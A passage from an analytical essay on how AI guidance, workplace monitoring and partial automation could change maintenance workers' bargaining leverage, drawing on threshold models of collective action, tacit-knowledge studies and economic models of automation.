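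r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the action stops growing when the share that has joined equals the share willing to join at that point.

Suppose the 100 people are maintainers deciding whether to strike. An employer that finds and removes the second person in the chain prevents the strike, even though the other 98 would each have joined once enough colleagues had. The employer doesn't need to identify those 98 or change their minds. Monitoring can also prevent the strike without removing anyone. If it frightens each worker into waiting for one more colleague to join first, the thresholds run from 1 to 100 and nobody starts.

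The evenly spaced thresholds make this chain unusually fragile. Granovetter calculates that if 100 people gather at random from a large city with the same mix of thresholds, the riot ends with one person or none about half the time. Many strikes would fail in the same way even without monitoring. But he finds a similar jump with more realistic thresholds, which follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When their spread passes a critical point, the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100.

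Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, question whether people follow their thresholds so exactly. They reran the model with simulated people who acted against their thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average. With thresholds close to Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their thresholds exactly. With slight randomness, every group reached it within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted early and filled the gap. Groups of 1,000 reached it in about ten rounds.

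This is a serious objection to the idea that an employer can stop a large action by removing a few leaders. It applies less to maintainers because their crews are often small, and Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness helped much less in groups of ten. Whether a crew the size of Crozier's, with about a dozen mechanics to a workshop, took action would still depend heavily on who was in it. The simulated people could also join early and back out without penalty, while a worker who speaks up too soon in a closely monitored plant may lose his job, and the others will see what happened to him.

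Small crews have an advantage that these models leave out. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a theory of why revolutions come as a surprise, assumes that each person has too little influence to affect the outcome. People therefore choose sides by weighing the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of hiding what they think. In a crew of 12, each member can see that a walkout might fail without him, which gives him another reason to join if he cares about the result.

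Kuran's theory also suggests that monitoring could mislead the employer. People who dislike a government hide their views while the opposition looks weak, so the government seems more secure than it is. A small event can then persuade a few people to speak openly, which makes it safer for others to do the same. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would fall. A company that records every conversation may likewise hear a lot of polite agreement from workers who are hiding their discontent. Monitoring would still make a strike less likely on any given day, but the employer might have little warning of a strike that succeeded.

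### Eighteen right flags and 200 wrong ones

To remove early movers, the employer first has to find them. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 20 are organizing a joint action. Its monitoring software flags 90 percent of the organizers and only 2 percent of everyone else. That sounds accurate, but the second group is much larger:

0.90 × 20 = 18 right flags

0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 wrong flags

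Only 18 of about 218 flags, or one in 12, are correct. When few people do what a detector is meant to flag, even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem.

What the company does next depends partly on how quickly it can replace people. Suppose it removes all 218 people the software flags, and each empty position costs $5,000 a day until someone fills it. The removals cost $196 million if replacement takes 180 days and $33 million if it takes 30. Suppose also that the company could settle the dispute for $100 million, and that removing the organizers would cut the chance of a joint action from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected saving would be 0.4 × $100 million, or $40 million, which exceeds the cost of the removals only if replacement takes 30 days.

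The false alarms therefore protect only workers who are slow to replace, because the company can tolerate wrongly removing 200 workers who are quick to replace. Removing slow-to-replace workers would probably hurt the company more than this calculation indicates, since the 218 might include everyone who knows how to run the water plant.

This protection depends on the company being willing to settle. A company that would never settle has to compare the cost of the removals with the full cost of a stoppage. With a 180-day replacement time, cutting the chance of a stoppage by 0.4 is worth 0.4 × $100 million a day × 180 days, or $7.2 billion, far more than the $196 million the removals would cost. A ruler who treats any concession as a threat to his power might reason this way.

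The company can also reduce the false alarms. A second, equally accurate check that made unrelated mistakes would leave about 16 correct flags and four wrong ones. Investigators who relied on the same messages and movements as the software would rule out fewer of the false alarms, since they'd tend to suspect the same innocent people. The company might also be able to narrow its search. If all 20 organizers belong to a maintenance crew of 200, checking only that crew gives the same 18 correct flags and about four wrong ones. Maintainers are easy to single out, so the base-rate problem protects organizers among them less than it would protect organizers scattered across the company.

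The law in the US and most other democracies forbids firing people for organizing, but a company can find other grounds for firing them or remove them by changing their shifts. It could also warn all 218. Warnings would take little effort and might raise many thresholds, but the organizers would then know the company was looking for them.

Sabotage differs from organizing because one person can do it alone, so monitoring can't stop it by keeping others from joining. It is also even rarer. With one saboteur among 10,000 staff, the same software would produce about 200 wrong flags and, at best, one right one. Monitoring has a better chance if it tracks what people do to the equipment instead of trying to predict who is dangerous. A system that already compares each repair step with a procedure can flag mismatches for review, and a record of who did what makes it harder to cause damage anonymously.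 This raises q, the risk of getting caught, and may deter people whom the software could not have identified beforehand. But technicians also depart from procedures for good reasons, especially when a fault is new, so checking their work this way produces false alarms too.

False alarms also raise what the company must pay to keep people working properly, according to Shapiro and Stiglitz's formula. Suppose the company repeats its search every month and fires everyone it flags, and its mistakes fall on workers at random each time. A loyal worker then has roughly a 2 percent chance of losing his job each month, which adds about 0.24 a year to b, the rate of job loss for other reasons. With q at 2, the surplus needed to keep him working properly rises from 0.25 to 0.37, because good behavior does less to protect his job.

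### How quick replacement strengthens monitoring

Monitoring and AI guidance are separate reasons to expect an early loss of leverage, but each makes the other more effective. An employer that can replace a technician within days can act on weak evidence and carry out its threats, so α rises toward 1. The technician also has more to fear from losing his job. If guidance lets novices compete for the same work, he will take longer to find another position, so a falls. If a was 0.3 of the 0.5 in the example and drops to 0.1, then with q at 2 his surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Having more to lose also raises his strike threshold, for the same reason that Granovetter expected people in insecure jobs to be cautious.

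Monitoring also shortens the replacement time by letting the employer prepare substitutes before a walkout begins. If guided substitutes need 30 days to restore the work and the employer learns of the walkout 20 days ahead, it can start preparing them immediately and lose only ten days of output.

However, the approach of robots could weaken the threat of dismissal, because someone who expects to lose their job soon anyway has less reason to protect it. If technicians expect robots to replace them in about two years, b rises by roughly 0.5, and the surplus in the last example rises from 0.15 to 0.4. An employer that announces its automation plans early may need to pay its remaining technicians more to keep them careful, or monitor them even more closely.

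In the running example, guidance had already cut leverage to $1.5 billion. If monitoring cuts the chance of starting from 0.5 to 0.1, leverage falls to 0.1 × $100 million × 30, or $0.3 billion, a thirtieth of the original $9 billion.

The drop to 0.1 is an assumption, and it is more plausible when replacement is quick. If replacement takes 180 days, the same drop would leave leverage at $1.8 billion. But an employer that can't spare its technicians may do little about the flags. If the chance of starting fell only to 0.4, leverage would still be $7.2 billion.

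## The case that tacit expertise keeps some workers indispensable

Both arguments for an early loss of leverage are strongest if an employer can replace maintainers quickly. The counterargument is that some maintainers would still take months or years to replace, because AI-guided procedures would leave out much of what makes them good at their jobs. How far this is true depends on how much of their know-how is tacit and what stops them from passing it on.

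The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, as Collins (2001) notes. Most cyclists have it too, since they can't explain how they stay upright. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a broader definition that also includes what people could explain but haven't.

The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they want to keep it to themselves or don't realize that others lack it. Somatic knowledge is bodily skill, such as the skill to build or handle equipment. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans count such skill as crucial in scientific disputes. Collective knowledge is judgment that people learn by belonging to a group. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's book on tacit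 knowledge, Collins locates collective knowledge in society and thinks it lets humans, unlike machines, adapt their actions to the social context.

In a fab, relational knowledge might be that one pump always reads slightly high. Somatic knowledge would include the feel of a bolt about to strip. Collective knowledge might cover what the crew counts as clean enough, or which alarm can wait until the next shift, and those judgments could change after a bad week. Recordings should capture relational knowledge fairly easily (the drawings Crozier's mechanics hid were of this kind). The case that workers are indispensable is stronger where their knowledge is somatic or collective.

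### Where written instructions failed

In the classic study, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) examined laboratories' attempts to copy a new laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970 that it had built a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which nobody else had achieved. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique. The laser either worked or didn't, so it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how.

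Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls and staff who moved between them, and they often needed another visit after a failed attempt. But someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Some of the missing knowledge was relational, meaning that scientists could have shared it but didn't. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask never learned what they were missing.

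But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people considered insignificant until an experienced scientist from another laboratory noticed it. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group couldn't achieve that precision. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, a third used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

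This is good evidence that documents can fail even when the readers are experts. But the laser was new, and one scientist working on it admitted having four contradictory theories of how it worked. Engineers understand an etching machine better once it has been on the market for years. A later account of the same research adds that nobody succeeded when their informant was a middleman who hadn't built the laser himself. An AI system that has never repaired anything is in a similar position, although it could draw on recordings of hundreds of successful repairs.

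Photocopiers in the 1980s were closer to fab equipment because they were complicated commercial machines with thick manuals. Xerox had tried to make its technicians easier to replace. Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that when the supply of military-trained technicians dried up after the Vietnam War, the company decided to use less skilled people. It gave them manuals with decision trees that told them which test to run and which part to swap without explaining how the machine worked. Xerox soon gave up on hiring less skilled staff but kept the manuals.

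Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, took the company's three-week course on one copier and then studied the technicians at work. He found that they solved the most baffling faults by talking to each other. In one story he recorded, two technicians spent four hours on a machine that kept crashing with the same error code. The manual listed parts to replace for that code, but the faulty part wasn't among them. A new circuit board had changed how the machine failed, and the only clue to the broken part was a second code that appeared occasionally. One of the technicians told colleagues the whole sequence so that they would recognize it.

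Xerox's retreat is probably the closest historical test of the replaceability argument, and the result counts against it. However, a printed decision tree can't cover a circuit board released after it was printed. Xerox tried two other approaches in the 1990s. In 1991 its researchers showed technicians an AI system for diagnosing faults, and the technicians replied that it covered only common faults they already knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and checked themselves. In an early French trial, 40 technicians with Eureka had parts costs and repair times about 10 percent lower than 40 similar technicians without it. KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge* describes technicians in Brazil who were about to replace a $40,000 machine when they found a Canadian tip about a 90-cent connector.

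Much of what Orr's technicians knew was therefore relational, since they could tell each other about it and eventually typed it up. That weakens his study as evidence that expertise can't be captured. But Eureka's users were trained technicians, and the trial didn't test whether novices could have followed the tips. Xerox also needed its technicians' goodwill. The technicians turned down payment for tips because they thought it would reward quantity, and chose to have their names attached instead. Brand reports that one veteran had stopped making suggestions years earlier, after Xerox credited his idea to the person who took his phone call.

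Even in nuclear plants, where workers must follow detailed written procedures exactly and should have little room for tacit judgment, the procedures can't cover everything. Bourrier studied scheduled shutdowns at two American plants in 1992 and 1993 and found that both had to cope with incomplete procedures and unplanned repairs. One plant spent 18 months preparing for each shutdown and kept as many engineers on hand as foremen. A technician there whose procedure didn't fit had to tell his foreman, who asked an engineer to change it. At the other plant, foremen and their crews rewrote procedures themselves, but a committee of senior managers had to approve any change that affected safety equipment.

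Both arrangements seemed to work, so a plant has some choice about who supplies the judgment that its procedures lack. If engineers supply it, technicians become easier to replace and the plant depends more on its engineers. An AI system that revised its own instructions would take over the engineers' role. At a French plant that Bourrier had studied earlier, workers filled the gaps in the procedures themselves, which helped them keep some autonomy and power.

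### How long it takes to rebuild know-how

Some of the longest estimates of the time needed to rebuild lost expertise concern nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the world could, in a limited sense, uninvent these weapons if design work stopped and nobody learned from the existing designers. Making them again would then partly require reinventing them.

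According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Soviet intelligence obtained a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team still took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even though more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

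Weapons designers said in interviews that a new colleague needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried and failed to write everything down in a classified textbook. Part of their work resembled maintenance, because they had to judge whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered. In the late 1980s, the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 requests for such judgments a month for each weapon system.

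MacKenzie and Spinardi give several reasons for caution about their argument that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. The Soviet and British projects also had to produce plutonium, so their timetables don't show how long the design took. Outside the US, every country's first test seems to have worked, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. Some of the testimony came from people who opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress how much their judgment mattered. Maintainers who say it would take years to replace them have a similar reason to give a long estimate.

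Chip companies move people as well as documents when they open a new plant. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had complete records of its process when it built its first plant in Arizona. It still sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought experienced technicians over from Taiwan. In July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, and its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Local construction unions rejected that explanation. The plant began volume production at the end of 2024, and TSMC later said that its share of working chips was comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan.

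The Arizona case suggests that know-how can move to a new continent within a few years if enough experienced people move with it. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because a year in Taiwan also includes plenty of ordinary training. Also, the delay was in installing machines, which takes skills that only partly overlap with those needed to maintain them.

Intel copes differently with what it can't write down. Its Copy Exactly policy requires a new fab to duplicate the plant where Intel developed the process, down to details such as pipe diameter, unless there is a very good reason to change something. Intel copies many details without knowing whether they matter, because any of them might turn out to matter as the laser's transformer did.

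This policy is often a sign of how little anyone fully understands about a chip process, but it gives workers less leverage than it might seem to, because they can't bargain with knowledge that nobody has. Copying the equipment also makes the plant's success depend less on particular people, and a technician from an identical fab would be a nearly ideal strike-breaker. The bomb builders and the Arizona recruits had to start almost from nothing, whereas an employer facing a walkout would still have working machines, staff at other sites and the manufacturer's service engineers, so replacing its experts should take less time.

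### Recordings and rare faults

An AI system may be able to learn from examples what an expert can't explain. Autor's view that AI is good at acquiring tacit knowledge depends on this possibility. In one step of making a nuclear warhead, a worker had to watch a metal surface turn shiny and then slightly hazy, which meant that it was clean. MacKenzie quotes a report that no instrument matched the human eye at this. Today an employer could probably train a camera system on images that inspectors had labeled, without anyone defining "slightly hazy." Recordings might even reveal causes that experts had missed. For example, software that compared the electrical readings of a dozen lasers could have identified the transformer.

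Bodily skill is harder to hand over, since a novice who knows what to do may still be clumsy. The employer can partly make up for this with better tools, such as a wrench that stops at the right torque. A crew's collective judgment keeps changing as the crew deals with new problems, and during a strike those workers aren't there to keep the system up to date. This would probably make little difference after a month, but quite a lot after two years.

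Defenders of tacit expertise can also point to faults so rare that there are hardly any recordings to learn from. Suppose a fab's equipment can fail in 1,000 rare ways, each of which happens about once a century. The fab then has about ten rare faults a year. If they strike independently, the chance that the recordings already contain a particular one is

1 − e^(−λN)

where λ is how often that fault occurs per plant per year, here 0.01, and N is the number of plant-years on record. After five years of recording at one fab, the chance is about 5 percent, so almost every rare fault is new to the system. If the equipment makers pool five years of recordings from 40 similar fabs, N is 200 and the chance rises to 86 percent.

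Pooling repair knowledge helps only when the same faults happen elsewhere. Orr found that individual copiers were "quite idiosyncratic," and machines that a fab has modified for years may be too. Intel's identical plants would benefit more from pooling.

Experts haven't seen a new fault before either, so they have to work it out from how the machine is built. Orr's technicians valued the circuit diagrams in their manuals for this reason. An AI system could be given the same diagrams, and if it can reason from them well, the shortage of recordings matters less.

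In any case, rare faults would give workers little protection early in a walkout. At ten a year, the fab would expect fewer than one in 30 days and about five in 180 days. With the pooled recordings, the expected number of faults new to the system would be only 0.1 in 30 days and 0.7 in 180. An employer might well take that risk for a month, unless a fault could shut down something like the water supply.

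### When only a few are indispensable

Suppose the reply is right about 40 of a company's 2,000 maintainers, and replacing them would take years. A core of this size is plausible. One weapons designer estimated that the US had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and about 80 at the peak. But 40 people are much cheaper to win over than 2,000. A bonus of $1 million a year for each would cost $40 million a year, less than half of one day's loss in the running example. The same bonus for all 2,000 would cost $2 billion a year. The company could also watch 40 people more closely than it could watch the whole workforce.

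The bonus is a concession, so the 40 experts who receive it have leverage. But they have used it for themselves, and the other 1,960 workers get nothing. Those workers may even end up worse off, because experts who stay at work can supervise the AI-guided novices who replace everyone else.

The leverage of the 40 also depends on whether they can do each other's work. If any one of them could keep the plant running, a walkout would work only if all 40 joined. Even if each were 90 percent likely to join and decided independently, the chance of that would be only about 1.5 percent. If instead each is the only person who understands some vital system, losing even one would put the plant at risk. If each were just 10 percent likely to leave, again independently, the chance of losing at least one would be over 98 percent. Both figures are too extreme, because colleagues talk to each other and tend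 to leave or stay together, but they show why an employer would want an understudy for every expert.

Monitoring experts may work less well than paying them. A camera can show whether an expert turned up and what he touched, but it is harder to tell whether he mentioned everything he noticed. Like the laser scientists, he could answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing. A second expert might catch him, but the company would need one who wasn't also withholding information.

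The company also needs successors to its experts. If guided novices do all the ordinary repairs, fewer technicians will get the practice they need to become experts. This is deskilling in the sense that workers retain less skill. Gusterson (2005) describes a related problem at weapons laboratories, which were trying to train new scientists to maintain weapons they could no longer test. Even a new epoxy in an aging weapon could frighten a design team. As older experts retire, the remaining ones can ask for more. An employer that foresees this can pay for apprenticeships, but it has to start years ahead.

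In the earlier example with imperfect substitutes, leverage was $3 billion because guided novices could restore only 80 percent of output. Suppose only the 40 experts can restore the last 20 percent. If the company pays them to stay and they restore it by day 30, leverage falls to $1.5 billion. If they join the walkout and take two years to replace, leverage rises to 0.5 × ($100 million × 30 + $20 million × 700), or $8.5 billion, almost as much as before AI guidance. That figure assumes they stay away for the full two years, which they could probably do only by finding other jobs.

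## The case that partial automation strengthens the workers who remain

A third view holds that even if an employer can record everything its maintainers know, the workers who remain could gain leverage, because automation raises the daily loss (D) they can cause. A highly automated plant produces more, and on this view its few remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, so a stoppage in them would halt all production.

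### Output as a product of qualities

The usual model for this comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which describes production where a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because its O-rings, a kind of seal, failed. In the simplest version, output Y is a share of the best possible output, and each of the n tasks has a quality q between 0 and 1:

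Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks at quality 0.9, output is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Now let machines take over nine of the tasks and do each at 0.99, while a person still does the tenth at 0.9. Output rises to 0.99⁹ × 0.9, or 0.82. If that person stops work, the tenth quality is zero and so is output. The stoppage therefore costs 0.82 instead of 0.35, about 2.4 times as much, which would raise the daily loss in the running example from $100 million to $236 million. (The 2026 dispute at Samsung allows a rough comparison, since some of its lines are more automated than others.)

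Before automation, a worker doing any of the ten tasks could already halt production. Automation only increased the amount of production the last worker could halt, so that worker's gain in leverage is limited by how much output automation adds. Since quality can't exceed 1, the daily loss in this example can grow to at most 2.9 times its original size. If all ten tasks had started at a quality of 0.99, output would already have been 0.90, and perfect machines would have added only about a tenth.

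Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied Kremer's idea to AI and added the worker's time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at quality θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k, and output changes from (ah/n)ⁿ to θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Output rises if

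θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, when nine of ten tasks are automated, the machines need to be only 77 percent as good as the worker was to match the earlier output, because the worker now has ten times as long for the last task. They call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise workers' income when automation is partial. The model probably exaggerates the gain for maintainers, because it assumes that quality grows in proportion to time. Ten times as much thought may well improve a lawyer's advice, but more time doesn't improve a vacuum seal that is already tight. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) uses a different approach to reach a similar result, that automation displaces labor from some tasks and raises the return to skill on the rest.

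D can also grow because the plant's output becomes more valuable. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) asks whether people would be missed if they didn't go to work. They would be, as long as some tasks still need people, and what an extra worker adds then grows as fast as total output. If the value of a fab's chips tripled while the same crew ran the water plant, each member's contribution would triple too. Once machines can do every task, a worker adds only the computing power that would otherwise have done the job, and that amount stays constant however large the economy becomes.

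The slides also summarize a 2025 model by Jones and Tonetti, the most extreme version of the bottleneck view. In this model, if some tasks always require people, labor's share of income approaches 100 percent, but growth slows to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve.

### What automation leaves people to do

The O-ring model does not determine which task stays human. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, expected it to be a difficult one. The paper is mainly about control-room operators in process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." Operators typically watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so taking over requires more skill than routine operation.

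But watching gives them little practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while someone out of practice may send it swinging around the target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades with disuse. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skill. (Researchers have since tried to measure skill loss in people who work with AI.)

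Computer instructions may make this worse. Bainbridge argued that people who follow advice get no practice at thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the next step themselves. It is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. An AI system that could handle new faults would avoid this, but one that handled only familiar faults would leave technicians to solve the hard cases without having practiced on the easy ones.

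Bainbridge's argument is about how much a plant depends on skill, which isn't quite the same as how much it depends on its current workers. Suppose a practiced crew can recover from a serious fault in two days and an outside crew needs 20. Without its regular crew, the plant loses 18 more days of output. If years of watching screens have slowed the regular crew to 12 days, that difference falls to eight, so the crew has less leverage even though the plant is worse off.

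The employer can prevent this decline by paying for practice. Bainbridge suggested having workers take hands-on control for part of each shift or practice on simulators, and thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. That investment would also preserve the crew's leverage. Pay can also stay high after skills decline. Bainbridge mentions deskilled workers who insisted on high wages as the last sign of a status their job no longer justified.

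Later work mostly extends the argument. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that rely on critical technology to find where the ironies persisted. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) turned the worry about later generations into an economic model, in which young workers choose between higher wages now and experience that pays later. Automating junior tasks can disrupt how they gain that experience.

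Maintenance technicians may be less likely to lose their skills than the operators Bainbridge described. Robots that carry wafers don't reduce the practice technicians get repairing etching machines, and may give them more machines to repair. Technicians also usually have hours to find a fault, while an operator may have seconds, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Technicians' skills are at risk mainly if AI takes over the diagnosis or machines stop breaking down.

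### Whether the last task stays human

Several economic models imply that people could keep the last tasks for a long time. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the one before, so many firms do best to stop short of full automation and leave the rest to people. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep an essential physical task if replacing them would take more computing power than will ever be available.

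However, employers have more reason to automate a task when it is the last one in a job that still needs a human. Imas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. If the job has 19 other human tasks, the firm still needs the worker. If it has no others, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader's comment on the essay concludes that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

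*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) presents a model in which firms sometimes give AI a step that people do better, because the step belongs to a chain that AI already performs. Consistent with the model, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also does the neighboring ones. A technician who only confirms a diagnosis between two automated steps would be vulnerable to this, while one who has to reach behind a pump is safer, at least until robots can do that.

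Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the prospect of full automation complicates the prediction. Once full automation becomes credible, a worker may be contributing more than ever while the firm's alternative to employing him also improves. Maintenance workers who expect robots soon would have a reason to press their demands early.

### When many people can do the critical task

A critical task gives workers little leverage if the employer can find someone else to do it tomorrow. Ride-hailing, an example in Autor's slides, still needs drivers, but many more people can now do the driving. If a fab could replace the workers doing its last human task in one day, a walkout with a 50% chance of starting would be worth 0.5 × $236 million × 1, or $118 million, compared with the original figure of $9 billion.

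Kremer's theory avoids this problem by assuming that several low-skill workers can't do the work of one high-skill worker. AI guidance is meant to make that assumption false. The employer can also redesign the job. Gans describes how a hospital might split a radiologist's remaining work between a clinician, who talks to other doctors, and a specialist, who checks the AI. Remote diagnosis would split a maintainer's job in a similar way, though it might also create two groups that could each stop production.

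### Stocks, spare capacity and duplicate sites

Owners can also make each lost day cheaper. A chip company with finished chips in a warehouse can keep selling them after production stops. If it holds S days of output, the loss begins only after day S, and leverage becomes

p × D × (T − S)

or zero if the replacement time is shorter than S. With 20 days of stock, leverage falls by two thirds if replacement takes 30 days but by only 11 percent if it takes 180. Stocks therefore help most when guidance has already shortened the replacement time.

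Stockpiles of chips are expensive, though. Twenty days of output at $236 million a day would sell for $4.7 billion, and chips lose value as newer ones appear. A fab that normally runs day and night would also struggle to rebuild its stock after a long stoppage.

Although data centers can't store computing, an operator can move it from one site to another. Suppose an operator has five equal sites, each running at 80 percent of capacity. If one stops, the other four can carry the whole load. If two stop, the operator loses a quarter of its output. Workers at a single site would have almost no leverage, and joint action across sites is harder to organize, so duplication lowers p as well as D. But spare capacity that covers random faults may not cover a strike, because a union with members at all five sites can call them out on the same day.

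Automatic shutdown also limits the damage. Bainbridge recommended it wherever stopping a process is simple and cheap. If a fab's gas system can close itself safely, the owner loses production when a crew is missing but doesn't face an emergency. Owners can rely on shutdown less for systems that must keep running, such as cooling for a working data center.

### Automating where workers are paid a premium

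Workers who use their leverage to raise their pay give employers more reason to automate their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, examined this effect using US data from 1980 to 2016. They use "rent" to mean pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. Rents may come from bargaining, licensing or the wages firms pay to discourage slacking, but they exclude extra pay for specialized skill or unpleasant work.

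A technician who could earn $30 an hour elsewhere but is paid $40.50 receives a rent of 35 percent. If a machine can do the job for $35 an hour, the firm saves $5.50 an hour by installing it, but would have kept the technician at a wage of $30. If firms can automate high-rent and low-rent jobs equally well, they will therefore automate more of the high-rent ones.

To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and immigrant status. They estimated the share of each group's tasks lost to automation from the industries its members worked in, how much of their work was routine, and how far robots, software and specialized machinery had reduced labor's share of income in those industries. Then they looked for lost rents in two ways.

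One method compared wages inside each group. Workers near the bottom presumably earned no rents, so their losses showed how far automation had reduced the group's basic wage. For every additional 10 percentage points of tasks lost, the basic wage fell by about 15 percent. Higher-paid members lost more, which lowered the group's average by a further 3.7 percent. This implies that the automated jobs had paid rents of about 37 percent, or 28 percent after adjusting for working conditions. The other method tracked movement out of jobs with signs of high rents, such as few people quitting or large wage losses after a layoff. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of these jobs faster.

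Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives, and that losing this premium explains a fifth of the relative wage decline in exposed groups. They also estimate that the concentration of automation in jobs with such premiums offset 60 to 90 percent of its productivity gains, because a firm that stops paying the premium saves money without necessarily making the economy more efficient.

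The results show that automation removed well-paid positions, but not that employers aimed to break workers' bargaining power. They also concern routine tasks, by assumption, and the definition excludes workers whose high pay reflects rare expertise. Wages at the 99th percentile within exposed groups fell by about as much as wages at the bottom, which favors the bottleneck view because it suggests that the highest-paid workers kept their rents. This fits the model if some of the highest-rent tasks were impossible to automate.

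Two other papers link bargaining power to automation more directly. Leduc and Liu (2021) argue that the threat of automation reduces workers' bargaining power, particularly when firms find it hard to hire. In an early draft, *Institutions, Hold Up and Automation*, Presidente (2019) reports that countries with labor-friendly institutions invest more in industrial robots. Maintainers who rarely use their leverage may give firms less reason to automate their work, since unused leverage doesn't raise the wage bill.

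### How far the daily loss has to rise

For automation to leave maintainers stronger overall, the daily loss must rise by a larger factor than p × T falls. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the condition is:

D₁/D₀ > (p₀ × T₀)/(p₁ × T₁)

In the running example, guidance and monitoring cut p × T from 0.5 × 180 to 0.1 × 30, a thirtyfold fall. The O-ring example multiplies D by only 2.4, so leverage falls to 0.1 × $236 million × 30, or $0.7 billion. Fewer mistakes can multiply D by at most 2.9, so the plant's output would also have to become about ten times as valuable to restore the original leverage.

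The result is very different if the workers who do the last human task still take 180 days to replace and can organize as easily as before. Their leverage would be 0.5 × $236 million × 180, or $21 billion. The bottleneck view is therefore much stronger when combined with the case for tacit expertise.

The workers who remain could also keep most of their leverage even if the workforce as a whole loses most of its leverage. If 2,000 maintainers shared the original $9 billion, each had $4.5 million of leverage. If only 200 remain and share $0.7 billion, each has $3.5 million, and the other 1,800 have none.

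## How far AI guidance has let novices do experts' work

The assumed fall in replacement time from 180 days to 30 depends on how soon novices with AI guidance can do an expert's repairs, which few researchers seem to have tested. Most trials of AI guidance involve office work, where the software has access to the whole task and no manual work is needed.

### Faster learning in customer support

The best evidence that guidance speeds up newcomers comes from a company that sells business software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 of its customer-support agents as the company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents who had it solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced solved about 30 percent more, while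 the best agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most useful result for estimating replacement time is how quickly new agents improved. All of them started at about 1.8 solved problems an hour. Those without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months and were solving more than three an hour after five months. If guidance sped up maintainers' training by the same factor of four or five, the replacement time would fall from 180 days to between 36 and 45, not far from the assumed 30.

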